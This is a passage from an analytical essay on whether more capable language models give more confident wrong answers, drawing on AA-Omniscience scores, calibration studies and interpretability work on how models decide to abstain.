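OpenAI trained both models with reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, so comparing them does not show what such training does to a model that lacks it. OpenAI did not disclose how o3's training differed from o1's, and said more research was needed to explain the results. It attributed o4-mini's poor scores to the model's smaller size, since small models know less about the world. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA, and doubted that one internal test justified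 so many headlines. OpenAI has since marked the system as no longer in production.

### Reasoning can also improve stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with ordinary versions on six datasets, asking each model to place its confidence in one of ten bands. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. If reasoning training simply made models overconfident, we would expect them to be worse at reporting how sure they are.

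On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57% correctly, compared with 64% for its ordinary counterpart. Its confidence still separated right from wrong answers better (an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.64), so the improvement did not come from knowing more. Yoon and colleagues trace the improvement to the way reasoning models consider alternatives and go back over their steps, and they got some of the same benefit by showing ordinary models examples of such reasoning.

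The published tables probably contain an error. Two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical results to the third decimal place on every dataset. If one set was copied by mistake, six of the 36 comparisons are unreliable. The reasoning models still do better in 27 of the other 30.

This finding is compatible with AbstentionBench, because Yoon and colleagues asked models for a confidence estimate, while Kirichenko and colleagues mostly checked whether models expressed doubt without being asked. Reasoning can improve a model's estimate of whether it is right, but the model can still leave that estimate out of its answer, in which case it doesn't help an ordinary chatbot user.

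More reasoning doesn't always improve the estimate either. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how confident experts were in statements from climate reports. The model overstated their confidence by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% when allowed 384 tokens of reasoning. But the test concerns experts' confidence, so it is weaker evidence about a model's ability to identify its own guesses.

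Later reasoning models also show that such training need not eliminate abstention. GPT-5-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, although both are small reasoning models from OpenAI. Gemini 4 Carbon later combined high accuracy with a low conditional error rate. Their developers may have changed the reward, added unanswerable problems, or trained the models to abstain at a separate stage. As *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out, the leading companies do not document the reward functions they use for reasoning models, so outsiders cannot tell which of these changes was responsible.

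## The opposing view: how much a model guesses is its developer's choice, and answering more can be right

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 4 Carbon are capable recent models that often hold back when they are unsure, which suggests that capability doesn't make models guess. Part of the apparent rise in guessing comes from the way researchers count errors, and the rest comes from what each developer chose to build. A model that answers more may also serve its users better, even if it gets more wrong.

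Most of the evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a factual test that Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025. It has been run on a year's worth of leading models, and the published scores are detailed enough to estimate how many right and wrong answers many of them gave.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

Jackson and colleagues built the first version from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. These fields account for 44% of US wages. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or dropped ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure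 they were hard.

The models answer from memory, without search. They are told to give only the answer and told that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong, but not how much better. So a model that guesses on this test does so despite being asked not to.

Another model grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For a question that asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. A reply that admits ignorance but names two possible answers counts as not attempted, even if one of them is right, so some hedged guesses escape the penalty. The main result is the net score, which was almost identical across repeated runs, so chance has little effect on it.

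In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced this test with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on it, so results from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

Developers can practice on a published sample, which made up a tenth of the original questions. If many had trained their models on it, those models should do better on the public questions than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points across 86 models, with better results on the private questions.

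The test is also limited to questions in English, and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues warn that questions written by GPT-5 may favor models from the same family.

### A higher "hallucination rate" with fewer errors

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how misleading the conditional error rate can be. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), it had the highest accuracy of any model in April 2026, at 57%. Its "hallucination rate" was 86%, compared with 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* called hallucinations GPT-5.5's weak spot.

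The 86% figure for GPT-5.5 is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, not among all its answers. Those were 43% of all questions, and 86% of 43 is 37, so GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. Its net score in Jackson and colleagues' April listing was 20, which is the 57% it got right minus the 37% it got wrong.

Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* divided 86 by 57 and reported 1.51 wrong answers for every right one. The correct ratio is 37 wrong answers to 57 right ones, or 0.65. The article also assumed that Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5, and so concluded that GPT-5.5 made 2.4 times as many errors per right answer. Opus 4.7's published scores imply about 46 right answers and 20 wrong ones per hundred questions, so GPT-5.5's ratio was about 1.5 times as high.

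GPT-5.5 also gave about a quarter fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, even though its conditional error rate was five percentage points higher. In November 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a conditional error rate of 81%, so it got about 49 of every 100 questions wrong.

This can happen even if the newer model never guesses where the older one abstained. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30. Its successor learns the answers to 25 of the questions the old model abstained on and corrects 10 of its errors, but otherwise behaves the same. It gets 75 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 5. No reply has become worse, yet the conditional error rate has risen from 50% (30 of 60) to 80% (20 of 25). When nothing else changes, the rate rises whenever a model learns a larger share of the questions it used to abstain on than of those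 it used to get wrong.

The questions a model still misses are fewer and usually harder, which could raise or lower the rate. Some questions are hard because they invite a particular mistake, such as confusing two court cases with similar names. A model may keep getting these wrong long after it has filled ordinary gaps in its knowledge. Others are hard because the facts are obscure, which should give a model more reason to abstain.

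Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the number of questions without a full answer (abstentions and partly right answers) fell from about 12 per hundred to 6. Wrong answers fell by a smaller proportion, as in the example. But it's impossible to tell from these totals whether GPT-5.5 learned the answers to the questions GPT-5 had declined or started guessing at some of them. Researchers could find out by giving both models the published questions and comparing their replies to each one.

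A model's conditional error rate can also stay the same while its errors fall. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than the previous leader, xAI's Grok 4, but had a conditional error rate of 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at most 39% accurate, so it must have got at least 54 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with about 41 for Gemini 3 Pro.

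Counting the conditional error rate toward a ranking can also lower a model's score when it learns a correct answer. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the conditional error rate makes up 5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 68 questions per hundred right and 22 wrong, and gives no full answer to the other 10. If it learned the answer to one of those 10, its accuracy would rise by one point, which would add 0.10 points to its index. But its conditional error rate would rise from 68.8% (22/32) to 71.0% (22/31), which would subtract 0.11 points. Its index would therefore fall slightly, even though it made no additional errors.

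How errors are counted explains only part of the pattern, however. As a share of all questions, OpenAI's o3 gave about twice as many wrong answers about people as o1, and a shrinking denominator cannot cause that. It also cannot explain why GPT-5.5 gave about 15 more wrong answers per hundred questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro, since the two models gave almost the same number of right answers.

### Similar capability, different amounts of guessing

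The table gives approximate results per hundred questions, calculated from Artificial Analysis' published scores. Because those scores are rounded, some entries could be off by one or two. The Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 results include a fallback, a second model that takes over some requests.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
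| Nov. 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% |
| Nov. 2025 | Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| Nov. 2025 | GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Apr. 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 34 | 36% |
| Apr. 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 50% |
| Apr. 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Oct. 2026 (v1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% |
| Oct. 2026 (v1.1) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 50% |
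| Oct. 2026 (v1.1) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |

Over the year, the most accurate models gave fewer wrong answers. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, with GPT-5 giving 49 wrong answers per hundred questions and Grok 4 giving 39. GPT-5.5 led in April 2026 with 37, and Fable 5.1 led in October with 22. These numbers should have risen if capability made models err more assertively, in the sense of giving users more false answers.

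Models with similar accuracy also guessed at very different rates. GPT-5 and Grok 4 got the same number of questions right, but GPT-5 got about 10 more wrong. GPT-5.5 got 2 more right than Gemini 3.1 Pro but 15 more wrong, so it was the better choice only if one right answer does more good than about eight wrong answers do harm.

General capability predicts guessing no better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on the Intelligence Index in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Later that month, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported the same score for Google's new model. Their conditional error rates were 51% for Astra, around 70% for Fable 5.1 and 4% for Argon. Argon was tested on version 1.1 and Astra on the original test, but the change of version is unlikely to account for such a gap, because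 Fable 5.1 took both and its implied rate moved only from about 73% to 69%.

The differences persisted. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Jackson and colleagues found that, among models whose developers publish the trained weights, larger models knew more but did not consistently guess less. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger models in the Kimi K2 family because its conditional error rate was only 51%.

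Anthropic's models in November 2025 followed the pattern of the earlier studies. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 20 more questions per hundred correctly than the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku, but also about 9 more incorrectly. Opus was still the better choice unless a wrong answer did more than about twice as much harm as a right answer did good.

A model that knows little can easily have a low rate. In Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 listing, the very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1%. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0% and a net score of zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. By September 2026 the best net score was 44, so a score of zero was no longer close to the top.

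### What changed between one model and the next

Successive models from one company give better evidence about whether developers choose how much a model guesses. In Jackson and colleagues' later listing, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 56 of every 100 questions right and 40 wrong, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 55 right and 22 wrong. Google had cut wrong answers by almost half and lost hardly any right ones.

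More caution alone would probably have lost more right answers. If Gemini 3 Pro's confidence had been as informative as the scores in Yona and colleagues' simulation, withholding enough answers to cut its errors from 40 to 22 would have lost about 9 of its 56 right answers. So even if Google chose to make Gemini 3.1 Pro more cautious, the model must also have had more knowledge, been better at detecting its errors, or both.

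OpenAI made a similar change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. At the highest effort setting, the conditional error rate fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Artificial Analysis published net scores of 43 and 44 for Astra at two other settings. If its net score at the highest setting was similar, Astra got about 62 of every 100 questions right and 19 wrong, compared with 58 right and 39 wrong for Sol.

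xAI's Grok 4.20 was more cautious than Grok 4 and gave fewer right answers. The conditional error rate fell from 64% for Grok 4 in November 2025 to 17% for Grok 4.20, the lowest in the April 2026 listing. But Grok 4.20 was not in the top three on net score, so its accuracy was at most about 32%, down from Grok 4's 39%. It may have declined questions it would have answered correctly, or it may have been less able to answer them.

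These changes took months, so a capable model need not have a high rate. But they don't show that anyone chose a particular rate. Guessing could have risen as a side effect of training for something else and fallen once the company noticed. OpenAI's call for more research into o3's results, for example, suggests the company had not expected them.

Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 show that it measures the trade-off, but not whether it wanted the newer model to answer more. Still, a developer that knows how often its model guesses, and could change that, is partly responsible if it doesn't.

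Rankings may also influence how much developers let their models guess. Artificial Analysis attributes Gemini 4 Argon's gains on the Intelligence Index partly to less hallucination, so a developer can now rise in at least one prominent ranking by making its model guess less. That weakens the claim that leaderboards push every developer toward guessing, although the index still gives accuracy twice the weight of the conditional error rate.

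How often a model abstains depends on its instructions as well as its developer's choices. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on SimpleQA Verified without further instructions, it declined only 2% of the questions. On AA-Omniscience, where the instructions invite it to admit ignorance, it didn't fully answer about 23%. The AA-Omniscience questions are different and may be harder, which could explain part of the gap. But people who type a question into a chatbot without such an instruction may get more guesses than the AA-Omniscience figures suggest.

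### When the model that answers more is the better choice

In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Out of every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 got about 9 more right than Carbon and 17 more wrong. The next table shows their scores when a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses the number of points in the first column.

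| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56.5 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 44 |
| 9 | −130 | 14 |

Fable 5.1 and Carbon score the same when the penalty for a wrong answer is 9/17, or about 0.53, of the credit for a right one. Because the published scores are rounded, the true break-even penalty could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.6. Fable 5.1 is better for people who mind a wrong answer less than about half as much as they value a right one, and Carbon is better for everyone else.

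A penalty below 0.5 is realistic when errors are easy to find. When they announced the test, Jackson and colleagues wrote that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as programming. A programmer can run code and discard it if it fails. Some factual answers are also easy to check. A lawyer who half remembers a case can look up the name a model suggests in a minute, and loses little if it is wrong.

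Suppose a user checks every answer, so that errors do no harm, and the effort of each check offsets a fraction *k* of the value of a right answer. If we ignore partly right answers, Fable 5.1 attempts about 90 questions and Carbon about 64. Measured in right answers, Fable 5.1 is then worth 68 − 90*k* and Carbon 59 − 64*k*, so Fable 5.1 is worth more whenever *k* is below 9/26, or about 0.35. When *k* is 0.1, for example, Fable 5.1 is worth 59 and Carbon 52.6, because the right answers the user misses through Carbon's caution are worth more than the checking it saves.

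The weakness of this argument is that most people don't check everything, and the participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment often couldn't tell which answers needed checking. About one in four of Fable 5.1's answers on this test is wrong, and if they all have the same tone, a user has to check all 90 to find the 22 errors. About one in 13 of Carbon's answers is wrong, and users can tell from its abstentions which questions need another source.

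When someone acts on answers without checking them, a wrong answer about a drug dose or a filing deadline can easily do more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. Carbon is then the better choice, even though it has learned fewer of the answers or withholds more of them.

Users also lose something when a model abstains, especially if they have to act anyway. Fable 5.1 attempts 26 additional questions and gets about 9 right and 17 wrong, so roughly a third are right. Someone who had to decide without further research, and whose own guesses were right a fifth of the time, would get only about 5 of the 26 right, so following the model would improve their decisions. However, people who know they are guessing can limit the damage, for example by making a choice they can reverse, but they see no reason to do so when a model states a false answer as fact.

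A model can also be more cautious than most users would want. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest conditional error rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but its net score was outside the top three and so no higher than 46, which means its accuracy was at most about 48%. Out of every hundred questions, it got only about 2 wrong but gave no full answer to about half. Carbon got at least 10 more right and about 3 more wrong, so Argon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does roughly four times as much harm as a right one does good.

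Abstaining is less of a drawback when the model can look things up. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which have relatively little knowledge but often abstain when they lack an answer, may work well in systems that pass unanswered questions to a search tool. In such a system, abstaining only adds the time of a search, while a confident guess may prevent the search. Knowledge still helps, because a model needs some to choose the right search terms. Asked about "MCP", a model with no knowledge of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, might search for "Multi Client Persistence".

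The choice between Fable 5.1 and Carbon would matter less if a model could answer everything and mark which answers were guesses. Users would keep the extra right answers and know which answers to check. A developer can build such a model only if the model can detect when it is guessing.

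## Do models know when they are guessing?

If a model has a good signal of its own errors, it fails to flag them because of how it was trained, and different training could fix that. Otherwise, some confident errors will remain however developers score or reward answers. Researchers have looked for such a signal in the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, in the confidence it states when asked, and in its activations, the numbers it computes internally before it produces each word.

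### Larger models judged their own answers better

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly without post-training. They had a model answer a question, then showed it its answer and asked whether it was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence.

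Larger models were better at judging their own answers in almost all cases, even though their answers were harder to judge, probably because their mistakes are more plausible. The answers a model rated more than 50% likely to be correct were right more often than its answers overall, and this gap widened with model size.

However, without worked examples in the prompt, the models gave most of their answers a confidence near 50%. When the researchers replaced one option in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above", even the largest model chose it too rarely. So a bias toward concrete answers can exist before post-training.

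Kadavath and colleagues also trained the models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The largest model's predictions were good on new trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.86. After training on trivia alone, its predictions were also good for arithmetic (0.93) but unreliable for math word problems (0.62) and for predicting the last word of a passage (0.61). The models may also have learned which questions are hard for anyone. But each of two similarly capable models with different pretraining data was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

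Training on human ratings made these models look badly overconfident. The researchers largely fixed this by dividing the models' internal scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The same number worked on three different tests. Dividing every score by the same number can't restore lost information, so the training had mostly exaggerated the models' confidence.

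GPT-4's calibration also got worse in post-training, according to results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that Kalai and colleagues reprinted. The report measures only calibration, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### What each stage of training does to confidence

More recent studies of open models compare successive stages of training. Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This encourages accurate probabilities, because training penalizes the model whenever it assigns a low probability to an answer in the examples. Preference training then widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers, and the usual methods set no limit on that gap.

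The results mostly fit this difference. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that pretrained models were well calibrated at almost any size, even below a billion parameters. A version of Mistral-7B stayed fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning but became clearly miscalibrated after preference training. In four open training recipes, Moon found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9.3 percentage points higher after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning. The recipes share some data, so they are not independent tests.

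*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern for a small Qwen model, and adds that reinforcement learning also harmed calibration. However, the researchers used an empty reply as the rejected answer in preference training on trivia and math questions. That teaches a model to prefer any answer to none, which may have caused some of the overconfidence.

The largest effect comes from *The Alignment Paradox*, which compared pretrained and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 22,000 trivia questions. The post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. But they also gave more right answers with that much confidence. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, confident right answers rose from 1,406 to 4,996, and confident wrong answers from 38 to 596.

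The published counts allow a rough estimate of how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The estimate assumes that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width on a suitable scale.

| Model | Wrong answers among those given with 95% confidence or more | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4% → 25% | 0.86 → 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% → 26% | 0.89 → 0.84 |
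| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3% → 11% | 0.85 → 0.88 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3% → 11% | 0.84 → 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% → 23% | 0.88 → 0.85 |

By this estimate, discrimination fell in three models and rose slightly in two. Post-training made all five much more confident, but it did not consistently make their confidence less informative. A user who trusts any answer with confidence above 95% will accept many more errors than before, but a developer could recover much of the old reliability by requiring a higher score.

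After post-training, agreement between a model's repeated answers no longer seemed to indicate whether they were right. Pretrained models tend to give different answers when they are unsure, so agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78. After post-training, the AUROC was 0.51, close to chance. When the researchers re-asked the questions that had produced confident errors, the models repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases. The AUROC of 0.51 may apply only to these very confident answers, since earlier studies of the same method averaged 0.79.

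*The Alignment Paradox* attributes most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the models' weights rather than to the chat format, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, but its results don't fully support this. When the researchers removed the chat format, about half of the additional confident errors disappeared in Mistral-7B, about two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. Even then, the post-trained models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the pretrained ones. So training had changed the models, but much of their overconfidence appeared only with the chat format.

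Training on problems with checkable answers changes when a model's confidence is useful. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same math problems. One copy imitated a stronger model's solutions, one was rewarded for right answers, and one wrote its own solutions while a stronger model guided its choice of each word (distillation). The researchers measured confidence by how concentrated the model's probabilities for the next word were.

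The original model's confidence, measured before any reasoning, predicted its success on problems with an average AUROC of 0.59. The figure was 0.64 after distillation, 0.53 after imitation and 0.32 after reward training. A value below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident about the problems it then failed. On the largest test, the reward-trained model scored 0.255. Reversing its confidence ranking would have given about 0.745, so its confidence still contained information about which problems it would solve.

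The models' order changed after the reasoning. Li and colleagues had each model solve every problem many times and took the most common answer. Counting only the most confident tenth of the solutions raised the reward-trained model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the accuracy of the other two by about five points each. This agrees with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately. The result may not hold for a question about a birthday, where there is little to work out.

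### How GPT-4o's confidence affected its choice to abstain

A model may have a useful confidence signal and ignore it when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use it. They turned SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple choice and gave 1,000 of them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the first round, the model had to choose an answer and got 63.7% right.

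The researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option. The raw probabilities were much too high, so the researchers corrected them using Kadavath and colleagues' method, with a divisor of 4.1 fitted on another 1,000 questions.

In the second round, GPT-4o saw the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. It got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Its confidence in the first round, measured before it had the option to abstain, predicted when it would do so. A rise of ten percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording, or how easy it was to find relevant information on Wikipedia.

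GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, which the researchers call its implicit threshold. A model that applied this threshold strictly would act as if a wrong answer lost about 3.3 points, but GPT-4o applied it loosely. The fitted curve implies that it abstained about 73% of the time at 57% confidence and about 27% of the time at 97%.

The threshold also depends on the prompt, which included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry" and a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. With the same prompt, the other models' behavior varied widely, and the researchers excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

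The paper's main text reports an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's confidence, which would be well above the usual range for factual questions. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and the questions were multiple-choice, some with obviously wrong options. The 0.90 also appears to describe the questions used to fit the correction. For the 1,000 test questions, a supplementary table reports 0.746 for GPT-4o and 0.63 to 0.70 for the three other models. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference between GPT-4o's two figures, and so is overfitting, because the correction has only one adjustable number. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes from the questions on which the researchers studied abstention.

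GPT-4o chose when to abstain much less accurately than even this lower figure would have allowed. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, abstaining removed about 34 right answers and 23 wrong ones per hundred questions, so about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right, compared with 69% of those it gave. Its choice to answer or abstain, treated as a two-level confidence signal, had an AUROC of only about 0.55. This estimate is approximate because GPT-4o sometimes favored a different option in the second round. Still, its probabilities contained far more information about its errors than it used, and training could in principle teach a model to use more of it.

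Part of the reason may be that models also rely on a worse signal. When Kumaran and colleagues asked the four models to state their confidence in words, the replies separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60. Yet this stated confidence helped predict abstention in every model, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers needed access to a model's activations, so they used Google's open Gemma 3 27B. They selected 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining and 25 on which that preference was weak. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to get a pattern they could add or remove while the model processed new questions.

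Removing the pattern raised abstention from 28.2% to 66.5%, and adding it lowered abstention to 7.0%. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence between the answers and the abstention option, and 26% to a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

This is good evidence that something in the activations controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. The researchers had defined high confidence as a large gap between the best answer and the abstention option, so the pattern may represent a general readiness to answer. Their measure of shifting confidence also included the probability of abstaining, which is almost the same as the outcome they wanted to explain. Accuracy on the questions Gemma attempted changed little, from 59.2% at the most cautious setting to 53.7% at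 the least cautious. The intervention mainly changed how often the model answered and did little to improve which questions it chose.

Kumaran and colleagues also looked for a better signal in Gemma's activations just before it answered. A detector trained on them reached an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below that of the model's own probabilities. By contrast, the add-on in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* detected information that the model's own judgment had missed. That add-on evaluated finished answers, which may be easier than predicting an error before the model has written anything.

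### How a familiar name can switch off caution

Whether a model answers may also depend on whether it recognizes the subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler patterns called features.

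Some features responded almost only to known subjects and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four categories. One of the features for unknown subjects responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", altered versions of familiar names.

These features affected whether the model answered. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model declined almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature made it decline much less often. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature. On average, though, strengthening that feature made the model decline only slightly less often, and the effects were weaker in larger models.

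The researchers found the features in the pretrained model, before it was trained as a chatbot. Post-training apparently connected these existing signals of familiarity to the response "I can't answer that".

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported a related mechanism in Claude. Its "can't answer" response is on by default, and features that respond to familiar names switch it off. The researchers suggested that hallucinations often happen when those features switch it off by mistake.

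This could explain why a more knowledgeable model guesses more, because a model can recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. Suppose a model answers whenever it recognizes the person in a question. A small model recognizes 20 of 100 people and knows the requested fact for 15, so it gives 5 wrong answers and abstains on 80 questions. A larger model recognizes 80 and knows the fact for 55, so it gives 25 wrong answers and abstains on 20. The larger model knows far more, but its conditional error rate (wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined) is 56%, compared with 6% for the small one.

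That step is still a hypothesis. Ferrando and colleagues discarded subjects that fell between known and unknown, where the mechanism should misfire. The effect could also reverse as models improve, if they learn facts about familiar people faster than they learn new names.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) comes closest to testing this. The researchers asked four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, about well-known, obscure and invented subjects. Even in the smallest model, the activations separated well-known subjects from obscure ones almost perfectly. Familiarity and factual reliability changed differently with size, so one is a poor substitute for the other. The study does not establish that larger models misfire more often. A direct test would be to ask models of several sizes for many facts about each of many people, and check whether false answers cluster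 on people the model knows only a little about.

*The Alignment Paradox* reports that confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month, and less common for more famous ones. This fits the hypothesis but is only weak evidence for it, because the range is very broad and facts about less famous subjects are harder to learn anyway.

### Confident errors and training models to confess

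Some errors may leave no usable trace inside the model. *The Alignment Paradox* examined confident answers with the logit lens, which estimates what word a model would produce if it stopped after a given layer of processing. In Mistral-7B, right and wrong answers developed in much the same way, with no word clearly favored until about the last 15% of layers. The paper found no early sign that an answer would be false.

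The logit lens shows only which words the model favors. The model's activations could also contain signs of uncertainty that never affect the choice of word, and a trained detector might find them. But if detectors fail too, rewarding honesty can't help with these errors. Yona and colleagues call them "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can correct them.

They also cite as evidence the confession training by Joglekar and colleagues (2025), which did not carry over from rule-breaking to hallucinations. A model that breaks a rule on purpose has represented the rule and the violation, but when it gives a wrong date, it may have represented only the date and not the error.

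However, the models may have learned to confess only to breaking rules. Researchers could check this by sorting the unreported errors by the model's internal confidence. If models fail to report even the wrong answers they gave with 30% confidence, signs of uncertainty were available and the training didn't teach the models to use them. If they report those and miss only the errors they made with high confidence, better confession training will not help much.

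### A measurement that would decide between the two readings

To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to compare the signal a model contains with the signal it uses. They would ask the same open-ended factual questions of one model before and after each stage of post-training, and of a weaker model from the same family. Each model would first have to answer every question, then would get the same questions again with the option to abstain. The researchers would measure how well three things separate each model's right answers from its wrong ones: its choice to abstain, the probability it assigns to its answer, and the best available detector trained on its activations. The detector would have to work on subjects it had not seen in training, because earlier detectors often failed on unfamiliar subjects.

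Suppose the detector reached an AUROC of 0.95, the level at which Yona and colleagues expect abstaining to lose few right answers, while the model's own choices reached 0.70. Most confident errors would then occur because the model failed to use information it had, and training could remove them. If the detector reached only 0.80 even before post-training, many confident errors would remain whatever the incentives. If the detector's AUROC were high before post-training and low afterward, post-training would have destroyed the signal.

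A model's choices set a minimum for the signal it contains. That minimum would be only about 0.55 for GPT-4o, but the estimate for Gemini 4 Carbon was 0.85 to 0.90, so at least one leading model seems to have a fairly good signal. The maximum is harder to establish because a better detector might always find signal that current ones miss. Only the developers can run the full comparison on the leading models, since outsiders lack both the activations and the versions from before post-training.

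## Does changing the scoring or the training reward change how often models guess?

Outsiders can't inspect the leading models' activations, but they can change the incentives and measure the effect. If models guess because right-or-wrong scoring favors it, penalizing wrong answers should make them guess less. Researchers have tested this by telling already trained models how a test scores errors, and by changing the reward during training. Both methods can greatly reduce guessing, but neither has reliably produced models that abstain when their confidence falls below the threshold the scoring rule implies.

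### Stating the rule in the question

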